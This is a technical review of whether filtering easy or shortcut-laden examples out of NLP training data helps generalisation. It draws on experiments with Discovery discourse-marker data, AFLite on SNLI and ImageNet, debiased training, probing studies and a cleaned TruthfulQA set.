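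| SST2 | whether a sentence about a film is favourable | 85.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| TREC | what type of answer a question calls for | 91.8 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| SICK-R | how closely two sentences are related | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| SICK-E | whether one sentence entails or contradicts another | 84.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| **Average** | | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

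All the scores are percentages of correct answers except SICK-R, which is a correlation multiplied by 100. The other results were:

| Test | Base | Hard | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDTB, coarse relations | 52.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| PDTB, fine relations | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 |
| Linguistic probes, average | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Marker prediction (the training task) | 20.6 | 9.3 | 11.5 |

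Sileo and colleagues conclude that removing simple examples harms transfer. They think this makes sense because the transfer tasks depend on lexical features (the words a sentence contains), and they see no sign that the harder pairs forced the encoder to reason at a higher level. They also conclude that breaking the link between the sentences had a negligible effect on transfer, and that better models could learn more from the data.

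### Could the gap be chance?

DiscoveryHard's transfer average is only 0.4 points below DiscoveryBase's. Sileo and colleagues report one score per encoder and task, and they don't report how much the scores would vary across random seeds.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) provides a rough baseline from encoders with random weights, where only the final classifier is trained. An untrained bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors and 4,096 outputs averages 82.8 on the same nine tasks. Training on DiscoveryBase therefore gains about 3.4 points over the untrained encoder, and filtering loses roughly an eighth of that gain.

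Wieting and Kiela repeated each test with five random seeds. The standard deviation for the untrained LSTM was 1.1 points on TREC and at most 0.5 on each of the other tasks. If trained encoders vary as much, and independently from task to task, the standard deviation of the nine-task average is the square root of the summed squares, divided by nine:

√2.20 / 9 ≈ 0.16.

The difference between two averages then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.23. On these assumptions, the averages of two encoders trained the same way would differ by 0.4 or more about one time in twelve. Trained encoders may vary less than random ones, which would make the gap more convincing, but scores on similar tasks such as MR and SST2 probably rise and fall together, which would make it less convincing.

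Small technical choices also matter at this scale. Sileo and colleagues copied their set-up from InferSent, an encoder trained on natural language inference. Wieting and Kiela retrained InferSent after changing how it handled the blank symbols that pad short sentences to a common length. Their version scored about 0.6 points lower than the published one, averaged over these nine tasks.

Half of DiscoveryHard's total loss comes from a 1.8-point drop on TREC, which is nine questions in a test set of 500. Sileo and colleagues note that questions are rare in their training pairs. Without TREC, the gap between the two averages shrinks to 0.2. DiscoveryHard does better on MRPC and CR, but only by about 12 sentence pairs and 8 reviews, respectively. It loses about 96 of 10,662 reviews on MR, which is harder to attribute to a small test set but could still be due to the training run.

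The 1.8-point drop on coarse PDTB relations is the largest outside marker prediction. But DiscoveryBig, which has about twice as many pairs as DiscoveryBase, also scored lower than DiscoveryBase on this test (51.3), though it scored higher on the fine relations (41.3) and the transfer tasks (86.9). Extra data of the same kind shouldn't make an encoder worse at recognising coarse relations, so differences of a point or so on this test are probably noise.

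These results are consistent with filtering having either a small harmful effect or no effect. A large benefit on these tests is unlikely, since DiscoveryHard did not beat DiscoveryBase on any of the averages. Other changes to the data had larger effects on transfer. Using only the ten most frequent markers, with the total number of pairs held constant, lowered the average by 0.8 points, and doubling the data raised it by 0.7.

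### Do the tests reward words or relations?

The explanation based on lexical features is plausible, because words alone are enough to do fairly well on these tasks. In Wieting and Kiela's results, averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words gives a mean score of 80.9 over the nine tasks. Six of the tasks have only one sentence or phrase as input, so they can't directly reward an encoder for learning how sentences relate, but they can reward it for learning which words signal a complaint or an opinion. Training on a pair that fastText assigns to "unfortunately" because of its negative vocabulary can help an encoder learn those signals.

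The losses weakly follow this pattern. Filtering lowered the average by 0.5 points on the six single-text tasks and by 0.1 points on the three sentence-pair tasks. Without TREC, the single-text loss is 0.3 points.

Even the pair tasks don't measure only reasoning about relations. Conneau and colleagues mention an earlier finding that just checking for negation words gives good accuracy on SICK's entailment task (SICK-E). So if filtering had taught the encoder to rely less on such words, its SICK-E score could have been lower as a result.

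Implicit relations in the PDTB are a better test. In a later benchmark by largely the same researchers, fastText scored 31.0% on PDTB relations, less than five points above always choosing the most common one, while BERT scored 52.2%. Adding up cues from individual words therefore achieves little there. Combinations of words can still help, and *Pre-trained Sentence Embeddings for Implicit Discourse Relation Classification* (2022) reports that simple word-pair features improved all of its neural models. If DiscoveryHard had taught the encoder more about relations, its scores on this test should have risen, but they were slightly lower on both versions.

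The probes don't show a shift away from words either. DiscoveryHard's encoder scored 62.7% at detecting whether two words had been swapped, compared with 63.1% for DiscoveryBase's, though an encoder that relied more on structure might do better on this probe. DiscoveryHard's encoder was also slightly worse at identifying which words a sentence contained (94.1% against 94.7%).

Another reason to expect only a small effect from filtering is that both encoders use the same fixed word vectors. Deleting pairs only changes how the LSTM learns to use those vectors, so the information they encode about word meaning remains.

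### What happened when the sentences no longer matched

The encoder trained on DiscoveryShuffled never saw a pair in which the second sentence had followed the first in the source text, yet its transfer average was only 0.3 points lower than DiscoveryBase's. It scored higher on the probe for detecting whether two clauses have been swapped, with 71.4% against 70.6%. That probe tests clause order within a single sentence rather than discourse between sentences, and shuffling the pairs doesn't change the sentences themselves.

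The LSTM model trained on DiscoveryBase seems to have used the relation between the sentences. Its marker-prediction accuracy fell from 20.6% to 11.5% after shuffling, whereas fastText's had risen when Sileo and colleagues shuffled the larger dataset. Shuffling doesn't change how well each sentence alone predicts the marker, so if the LSTM model had merely added up cues from separate sentences, its accuracy should have stayed about the same or risen.

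Sileo and colleagues warn against comparing the marker-prediction scores, because each version has its own test set. DiscoveryHard's score can't be fairly compared with the others, since its test set lacks the pairs that fastText could guess, and even an unchanged model would score lower on it. But DiscoveryBase and DiscoveryShuffled contain the same sentences and markers and differ in the pairing, so the drop in score from DiscoveryBase to DiscoveryShuffled is good evidence that the model used the pairing in some way.

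The model may still have relied on shallow cues. The second sentence probably repeats more of the first sentence's vocabulary after some markers than after others, and the products and differences of the sentence vectors could reflect this overlap even if the model hadn't learned why one sentence follows from another.

The model's design helps explain why this ability made so little difference to transfer. The marker classifier compares the two sentences, and Sileo and colleagues discard it. Training can still make the encoder's vectors easier to compare, but the transfer tests measure only that indirect benefit. The effect on the complete model could therefore be substantial even if the effect on the frozen vectors is negligible.

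### Easy pairs and badly labelled pairs

DiscoveryHard's 9.3% on marker prediction is about 16 times what random guessing would give with 174 markers, so the LSTM model learned a good deal from pairs where the true marker was outside fastText's top five. Some of what it learned may have been relations between sentences. Some was probably lexical, because fastText started from random word vectors and made only one pass over its training data, so it must have missed cues that a better-equipped model could find. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the easiest lexical cues become rarer, but not what an encoder would learn without any lexical cues.

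Filtering may also have raised the share of pairs whose marker was arbitrary or wrong, since a classifier seldom predicts those markers correctly. The harm from noisier labels could then have cancelled any benefit from harder pairs. Sileo and colleagues had no version of the data that separated the two effects.

Liu and colleagues tried a filter that targets bad labels instead of easy examples. They trained RoBERTa on hand-annotated PDTB pairs that originally contained a marker, removing the marker so that the model had to recognise the relation without it. They then measured how similar the trained model's vectors were for each pair with and without its marker. A low similarity suggests that the pair no longer expresses its labelled relation once the marker is gone. The filter deleted every pair whose similarity was below the average for its relation.

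The table gives F1 scores for recognising coarse relations in pairs that never had a marker, averaged over five training runs.

| RoBERTa's training data | PDTB 2.0 | PDTB 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs with the marker removed | 41.5 | 45.3 |
| Pairs kept by the filter | 44.4 | 44.5 |
| Equally many pairs chosen at random | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Pairs that never had a marker | 59.7 | 67.2 |

With the same number of pairs, filtering raised scores by four to five points, far more than the differences between the Discovery encoders. Compared with training on the full dataset, it raised scores by three points on the older treebank and lowered them slightly on the newer one. So deleting misleading pairs can help with discourse relations. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the encoder and the source of the labels, so we can't attribute the contrast to the filtering rule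 alone.

### Pretrained encoders and later uses of Discovery

BERT and its successors had replaced frozen LSTM vectors in most research by the end of 2019. Pretraining gives them far more information about English than GloVe vectors provide, and they can process two sentences together, comparing words across them at every layer. *DiscSense* reports that BERT predicted 32.9% of markers correctly on a version of Discovery with 20,000 pairs per marker, compared with 22.2% for the LSTM model.

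*Discourse-Based Evaluation of Language Understanding* (Sileo, Van-de-Cruys and colleagues, 2019) presents the benchmark with the fastText result on PDTB relations. The benchmark has 11 datasets on topics such as discourse relations, sarcasm and the function of remarks in a conversation. Sileo and colleagues trained BERT further on one of three datasets, then trained it on each target task and averaged the scores over eight runs.

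| Extra training for BERT | Average over 11 datasets | PDTB relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.5 | 52.2 |
| MultiNLI | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Nie and colleagues' mined pairs | 64.7 | 51.4 |
| Discovery, unfiltered | 67.0 | 55.4 |

Training on unfiltered Discovery pairs, including the easy ones, thus improved a model that already encoded a lot of information about words. The largest gain was on discourse relations in GUM, a corpus of varied texts, where accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.5%. But accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.8% on a dataset about whether news headlines support a claim. The extra training used only unfiltered pairs, so it is unknown whether DiscoveryHard would have done better.

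Other projects used the Discovery data. *ERNIE 2.0* (2019), a language model pretrained on many tasks, used it for its English task on relations between sentences. *Cross-Genre Argument Mining* (2023) used it to study whether language models can fill in missing markers.

*DiscoSense* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) is a multiple-choice test built partly from Discovery. A model is given a sentence and a discourse marker and must pick the human-written continuation from four options. Bhargava and Ng generated the three wrong continuations with language models and repeatedly replaced the ones that a RoBERTa model rejected most easily. After about 150 rounds, RoBERTa's accuracy had fallen from 86–90% to 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. People scored 95.4%, and the best model, ELECTRA, scored 65.9%.

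Bhargava and Ng also trained models on this data before training them on HellaSwag, a similar test without markers. ELECTRA improved from 86.9% to 91.5%, but most other models changed by less than two points, and BERT-large and RoBERTa-base got worse. This is the closest later experiment to a transfer test of filtered Discovery pairs, but it has no unfiltered control, so ELECTRA's gain might come from the extra training data rather than the filter.

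Systems for implicit relations have also improved greatly since the original experiment. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) uses a RoBERTa parser that chooses among 14 relations and "no relation", and correctly labels 67.8% of implicit cases in the newer treebank. DiscoveryBase's 40.0% was measured with different labels, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *BeDiscovER* (2025) asks language models in plain words what "just" or "otherwise" is doing in a passage, without using sentence vectors.

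DiscoveryHard might affect a pretrained encoder quite differently than it affected the 2019 LSTM. The encoder already represents which words are gloomy or cheerful, so losing the easy pairs should hurt it less. Because it can compare the sentences directly, it might also learn more from the hard pairs. But it could equally pick up subtler lexical cues that fastText missed, or waste capacity memorising arbitrary labels.

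## When models trained on filtered data generalise better

Filtering did not help the LSTM encoder that Sileo and colleagues trained on discourse markers, but it has helped some pretrained models on other tasks. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI: all 550,000 examples, 182,000 that AFLite kept, and 182,000 drawn at random. They stopped the filter earlier than in the experiment that left 92,000 examples, because training on more examples of the task helps a model somewhat with unfamiliar data. They tested the three models on examples that other researchers had collected independently of SNLI.

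### Gains on HANS

The largest gains were on HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. It targets models that answer "entailment" because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and it covers three versions of this heuristic:

- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
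- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The judge near the lawyer slept" does not entail "The lawyer slept".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors".

Le Bras and colleagues used only pairs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer, so a model that always followed the heuristic would score 0%. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

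| Heuristic | Full data | Random subset | Filtered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 (2.2) | 56.6 (14.7) | 94.1 (3.5) |
| Subsequence | 28.2 (3.4) | 19.6 (5.6) | 46.3 (6.0) |
| Constituent | 21.7 (7.1) | 13.8 (2.9) | 38.5 (15.2) |

Training on a random third of the data lowered all three scores, but the filtered model, trained on the same amount, beat the model trained on all the data. The evidence is strongest for the subsequence pairs, where the filtered model leads the full-data model by 18.1 points. With five runs each, the standard error of this difference is √((6.0² + 3.4²)/5) ≈ 3.1. On constituent pairs it leads by 16.8 points, but the runs varied so much that the standard error is about 7.5. The filtered model still answers "entailment" for more than half of the pairs in each group.

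Part of the gain could come from the model answering "neutral" more often. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would score 100% on these pairs, and AFLite left SNLI with many more neutral examples than contradictions. Scores on the HANS pairs whose premise entails the hypothesis would show whether this happened, but Le Bras and colleagues evaluated only the non-entailment pairs.

HANS also tests more than the overlap heuristic. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and found that it got only 56.2% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right, but 93.6% of the MultiNLI non-entailment pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. They point out that HANS requires understanding passives and adverbs like "probably", which are rare in those MultiNLI pairs. So a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

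Filtering gives the SNLI models no consistent advantage on other tests. NLI Diagnostics is a set of handcrafted examples grouped by the kind of knowledge or reasoning they need, and the stress tests target known weaknesses of inference models.

| Test | Full data | Filtered data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostics: world knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8 | 58.7 |
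| Diagnostics: predicate-argument structure | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| Stress tests: competence | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests: irrelevant additions | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Stress tests: typos | 79.8 | 79.5 |

The clearest difference here is the filtered model's 2.7-point deficit on predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom), which is nearly four times its standard error. This is surprising because the model had improved on pairs like the one about the doctor and the actor. It suggests that the HANS gain came more from dropping the overlap heuristic than from handling sentence structure better. The model trained on the random subset scored highest on world knowledge, at 56.4%.

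Le Bras and colleagues also trained the full-data and filtered models further on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a deliberately difficult dataset with three rounds of examples. The filtered model led by 6.6 points on the first round, 0.8 on the second and 2.7 on the third. This comparison has no random subset and no repeated runs, so the two smaller leads are weak evidence that filtering helped.

### What deletion costs

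The same method, AFLite, gave a worse result on images. Le Bras and colleagues used it to select 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained image classifiers from scratch on that selection. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that such models often misclassify.

| Classifier | Full ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
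| EfficientNet-B5 | 16.5 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 20.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

AFLite selected better training images than random selection did, but discarding 60% of the data roughly halved accuracy compared with training on the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa could do without the discarded data because it had learned a great deal about language before it was trained on SNLI, whereas the image classifiers had no comparable pretraining. ImageNet also has many more classes, so each one has fewer examples to spare. The Discovery encoder was closer to the image classifiers, since only its word vectors were pretrained.

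Filtering can also lower the quality of the remaining examples. Human accuracy was ten points lower on the more strictly filtered version of SNLI than on the original. Le Bras and colleagues calculated this accuracy from the five labels that each validation example already had, so the drop probably means that annotators disagreed more often about the remaining examples and that some of these are ambiguous rather than difficult.

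The filter was right to delete another example, which, unlike the one about the smiling man, had the wrong label. It pairs "The dog is catching a treat" with "The cat is not catching a treat" and is labelled "contradiction", although the premise implies nothing about a cat. The word "not" probably made that label easy to predict.

Training can also give easy examples less weight instead of removing them. In *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2023) use a small auxiliary network to set the weight of each training example. This network is trained to increase the main model's error, so it gives more weight to examples that the main model gets wrong. The standard version adds a constant to keep every weight above zero, while a second version allows weights of zero, which remove an example's influence. They trained BERT on three tasks and tested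 each model on ordinary examples and on a set designed to penalise reliance on a known shortcut.

| Training | Inference: ordinary | Inference: HANS | Fact checking: ordinary | Fact checking: Symmetric | Paraphrase: ordinary | Paraphrase: PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 84.4 | 62.6 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 90.8 | 36.0 |
| Weights can reach zero | 80.1 | 69.9 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 83.8 | 51.3 |
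| Weights stay above zero | 83.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 53.7 |

Letting the weights reach zero raised scores on all three shortcut tests but lowered them by 4 to 7 points on ordinary examples. Keeping the weights above zero gave better results on both the shortcut tests and ordinary examples. It is also less drastic than deleting examples, because the model first made three passes over the whole dataset and an example's weight could rise again later.

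### Reversed cues in TruthfulQA

In 2026, Namjoo and colleagues tested whether their cleaned version of TruthfulQA makes better training data. They froze nine existing text encoders and trained a logistic regression on their vectors to distinguish true answers from false ones. They trained it on all 790 answer pairs, the 476 pairs that Audit-Prune kept, or a random 476.

The researchers built two test sets of 131 questions each. The first reverses TruthfulQA's usual style. Its false answers generally open with a negation, contain a hedge and have 13–18 words, while its true answers are plain positive statements of 7–10 words. The second has factual questions on neutral topics, with answers written without regard to style. A language model wrote both sets, and a second model and then the researchers checked them. For each question, the classifier has to prefer the true answer over the false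 one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Encoder | Reversed: full | Reversed: random | Reversed: cleaned | Natural: full | Natural: cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
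| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |

The first five encoders did significantly better on the reversed answers when trained on the cleaned data. With the full training set, the Llama classifier got 35 of the 131 questions right, far fewer than guessing would, because it favoured answers in the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. With the cleaned set it got 59, about what guessing gives. Cleaning removed this misleading preference, but there is no sign that the classifier had learned to recognise true answers to these questions.

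The other four encoders, BGE-Multi-Gemma2 and the three Qwen2.5 models, did not improve significantly over training on the full data. Namjoo and colleagues observe that encoders that did not improve were typically doing well already. That fits BGE-Multi-Gemma2, but Qwen2.5-0.5B stayed near 50% with every training set, and ModernBERT improved from 61.8%. Cleaning improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 4.6 points over the full set but by 19 points over random subsets of the same size, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6.1.

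No encoder's score on the natural answers changed significantly after cleaning, but seven of the nine fell, and the average dropped by 2.4 points. Random deletion lowered the average by 1.5 points, so most of any real drop probably comes from having fewer examples.

The reversed set is about as favourable to cleaning as a test could be, since it reverses features that Audit-Prune had balanced. Even so, a classifier that used only the six surface features scored 0% on it after training on the cleaned data. Cleaning had reduced that classifier's AUC to 0.528, but it still slightly preferred the wrong answers, and a slight preference is enough to decide between two answers when the classifier has no other information.

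### Whether the cue leaves the representation

A model that no longer follows a cue might still encode it in its vectors. The main experiments on this question use debiased training more than deleting examples. Debiased training keeps all the examples but reduces how much the model learns from those a shallow model predicts well.

One common form is product-of-experts training. A shallow model learns to predict the label from a cue, such as word overlap, and the main model trains in combination with it. If *p*ᵦ(*y*) and *p*ₘ(*y*) are the probabilities that the shallow and main models give to label *y*, the combined probability is

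*p*(*y*) = *p*ᵦ(*y*) · *p*ₘ(*y*) / Σ *p*ᵦ(*y*′) · *p*ₘ(*y*′),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Training makes the combined prediction more accurate, and afterwards the main model works alone. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each 0.5. If the shallow model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability is already 0.9, so the main model has little to learn from that example. If the shallow model gives it 0.1, the main model has to raise its own probability to 0.9 just to bring the combined figure to 0.5.

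Debiased focal loss, a related method, multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *p*ᵦ)^γ, where *p*ᵦ is the shallow model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with *p*ᵦ = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with *p*ᵦ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. Deleting the first example would give it a weight of zero.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT with several debiasing methods. They then trained linear probes to detect cues from BERT's vector for a premise and hypothesis pair. One probe had to tell whether all the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise. They measured how easily it could do this by compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the yes/no labels without the vectors, divided by the number needed with a probe that learns as the labels are sent. If 1,000 labels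 take 250 bits with the probe, the compression is 4. A higher value means the cue is easier to extract.

| BERT model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on HANS, lexical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as shallow model | 4.8 | 75.3 |

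The HANS scores cover only non-entailment pairs, as before. All eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MultiNLI scored higher on these pairs than the ordinary model, and word overlap was easier to extract from the representations of all eight. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which brings debiased focal loss closer to deletion, also made the cue easier to extract. On SNLI, however, two methods improved HANS scores while making overlap harder to extract. Better robustness went with easier extraction in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, but each correlation rests on only six to eight models.

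Joshi and colleagues explain the result with their distinction between necessary and irrelevant cues. To interpret "not good" correctly, a model has to represent the combination of the two words, and a probe can read "not" from that representation. Debiased training pushes the model to learn how "not" interacts with its context, which may make the word more prominent in the vectors. The model doesn't need an irrelevant cue to interpret the text, so that cue should become less prominent once it stops predicting the label.

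They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers matched, and the presence of a 2 was an irrelevant cue. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the correct label. When they weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second, even when no correlation remained.

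To test on real text, they added "!!" to MultiNLI hypotheses so that 25% of the examples contained it, and 90% of those were neutral. They compared this irrelevant cue with word overlap and negation. One of their training methods, subsampling, deletes examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. The table shows compression.

| Training of RoBERTa-large | "!!" | Word overlap | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
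| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Deletion made "!!" much harder to extract but had almost no effect on the two necessary cues. The probe still detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues then removed cues from the vectors. Their method trains a linear classifier to find the cue, removes the direction in the vectors that the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the probe could no longer detect word overlap well, and accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment. Removing negation eventually lowered accuracy too, whereas removing "!!" made little difference. Hundreds of rounds may also destroy other information, but the contrast with "!!" supports the view that a model needs to keep necessary cues. So finding "not" with a probe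 after filtering is not evidence that the filter failed.

### Conditions for a gain

Filtering clearly improved results only on tests where following the training cue leads to the wrong answer. Results were mixed on test data that merely came from another source. Most of the transfer tasks for the Discovery encoders were of this second kind, so filtering had little chance to help there.

Enough examples without the cue must also remain. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted cues in small artificial tasks and compared filtering with three kinds of debiased training. As cues became more common, filtering's performance fell the most, because it left less and less training data. Filtering can remove more of a large mined dataset. If 80% of 19 million pairs contained a cue, deleting them would still leave 3.8 million.

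Those examples must be varied as well as numerous. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, balanced so that overlap could not predict the label, and it did poorly on low-overlap pairs. The two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires knowing vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing facts about the world. If a filter deletes nearly all the examples of one kind, the model loses the chance to learn the knowledge they require.

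The model must also be able to learn the task without the cue. In one of Ravichander and colleagues' tasks, BERT had to identify which of two lists began with the larger number. Giving less weight to examples with the planted cue raised accuracy on examples without the cue from 86.7% to 95.5%. On a task that required common sense to resolve pronouns, the same reweighting raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Deleting examples with the cue would face the same limit.

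Keeping difficult examples does not by itself make a model robust. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing training subsets on ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. In one, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. They measured the association between a background *a* and a class *y* as *P*(*a* | *y*)/*P*(*a*), which is 1 if the two are unrelated. If both classes were equally common, water and waterbirds would score 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Some methods that favoured difficult examples lowered this association, but that did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. Very small subsets were especially risky, because average accuracy could stay high while accuracy on that group collapsed.

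Finally, filtering should come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks trained for 70 passes over data in which a few examples contained a spurious pattern. After another 70 passes without those examples, the learned association was about as strong as before, because the remaining data lacked the pattern and so could not contradict it.

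## Shortcuts that survive filtering or form after it

Examples that remain after filtering can still contain shortcuts, even when the filtering is done before training. One way to find them is to filter with one kind of classifier and then look for cues with another kind.

### Cues the filter's classifier misses

Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite with Audit-Prune on TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUC that their six style features still reached at four sizes of the filtered dataset.

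| Answer pairs left | Random deletion | AFLite | Audit-Prune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 588 | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| 536 | 0.716 | 0.610 | 0.556 |
| 476 | 0.715 | 0.603 | 0.528 |
| 408 | 0.710 | 0.586 | 0.519 |

At 476 pairs, AFLite had removed about half of the signal above an AUC of 0.5, while Audit-Prune, which targets these six features, had removed nearly nine tenths. AFLite's result varied little over six runs (a standard deviation of 0.004), so chance doesn't explain the gap. Deleting another 68 pairs lowered AFLite's AUC by only 0.017.

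AFLite can miss these features because an answer's vector also reflects its topic and vocabulary, and a linear classifier adds all these contributions together. A true answer that opens with "No" can survive filtering because its other words push the prediction toward "false". But a classifier that looks only at the opening "No" can still use it.

Audit-Prune has the opposite weakness, since it can balance only the features it is given. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA after training on the answer options alone, compared with 68.9% for the six features. Some of that gap probably comes from the model's factual knowledge, but some could come from wording patterns that the six features can't capture. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a low AUC doesn't prove that their cleaned set is free of leakage.

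Partial-input tests gave similar results for AFLite on larger datasets. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on full and partial inputs, before and after filtering the data with RoBERTa's vectors. The partial input was the hypothesis for SNLI and MultiNLI. For QNLI, where a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question, it was the sentence.

| Dataset | Whole input, before | Whole input, after | Part only, before | Part only, after |
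| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 92.6 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| MultiNLI | 90.3 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| QNLI | 93.7 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

QNLI has two labels, so guessing gives 50% if the labels stay balanced. On that assumption, about two thirds of the sentence-only model's advantage over guessing survived a filter that lowered the full model's accuracy by 16 points. The SNLI figure is harder to interpret. It is well above one third, but AFLite left a surplus of neutral examples, and a model can gain accuracy just by favouring the most common label.

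### When deletion reverses a cue

Deleting every example that a classifier guesses correctly can reverse a cue, as it did with the 600 positive and 400 negative reviews. Gururangan and colleagues pointed this out in 2018, after initial experiments with removing the SNLI examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

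A more lopsided case shows how informative a reversed cue can be. Suppose 1,000 pairs contain a certain word, 900 with label A and 100 with label B, and the classifier answers A for all of them. The table compares deleting the 900 pairs it classifies correctly with keeping 100 pairs of each label.

| | Label A | Label B | Share with A | Information about the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
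| Original pairs | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Every correct guess deleted | 0 | 100 | 0% | 1 bit |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 bits |

The last column assumes that the two labels are equally common in the dataset as a whole, so a reader who knows nothing about a pair faces one bit of uncertainty. If a share *p* of the pairs with the word have label A, the uncertainty left after seeing the word is

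*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0.47 bits for *p* = 0.9. The word originally removed about half of the uncertainty. After the deletion it removes all of it, so an imperfect cue for A has become a perfect cue for B. The new cue does occur in only a tenth as many pairs, which gives a model fewer chances to learn it.

Balancing avoids this and keeps some ordinary examples. Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing cues across labels because the individual examples aren't wrong and the easy ones teach real facts about inference, for instance that a dog is an animal.

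Classifiers normally use many words at once, which makes a complete reversal less likely. Let *a* be the share of the A pairs that the classifier gets right, and *b* the same share for the B pairs. A single filtering pass leaves 900(1 − *a*) pairs with label A and 100(1 − *b*) with label B. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, 180 A pairs and 70 B pairs remain, so the share with A falls only from 90% to 72%. If *b* stays at 0.3, B pairs outnumber A pairs only when *a* is above 0.92. fastText guessed 21.9% of the markers in Discovery correctly, so even the broader top-five rule probably weakened most cues without reversing them.

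When a cue does dominate, refitting after each round limits the damage. If the filter deletes 70 pairs per round, the A pairs fall from 900 to 130 over eleven rounds, and a twelfth round leaves 60, against 100 B pairs. The filter has overshot, but by no more than one round's deletions, so deleting fewer pairs per round would reduce the overshoot. The filter can also now correct the error by deleting B pairs.

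AFLite's early stopping helps too. When the two labels are nearly balanced, classifiers trained on different random samples learn to associate the word with different labels. The predictability scores then drop towards 0.5, and AFLite stops because it deletes only pairs that score at least 0.75.

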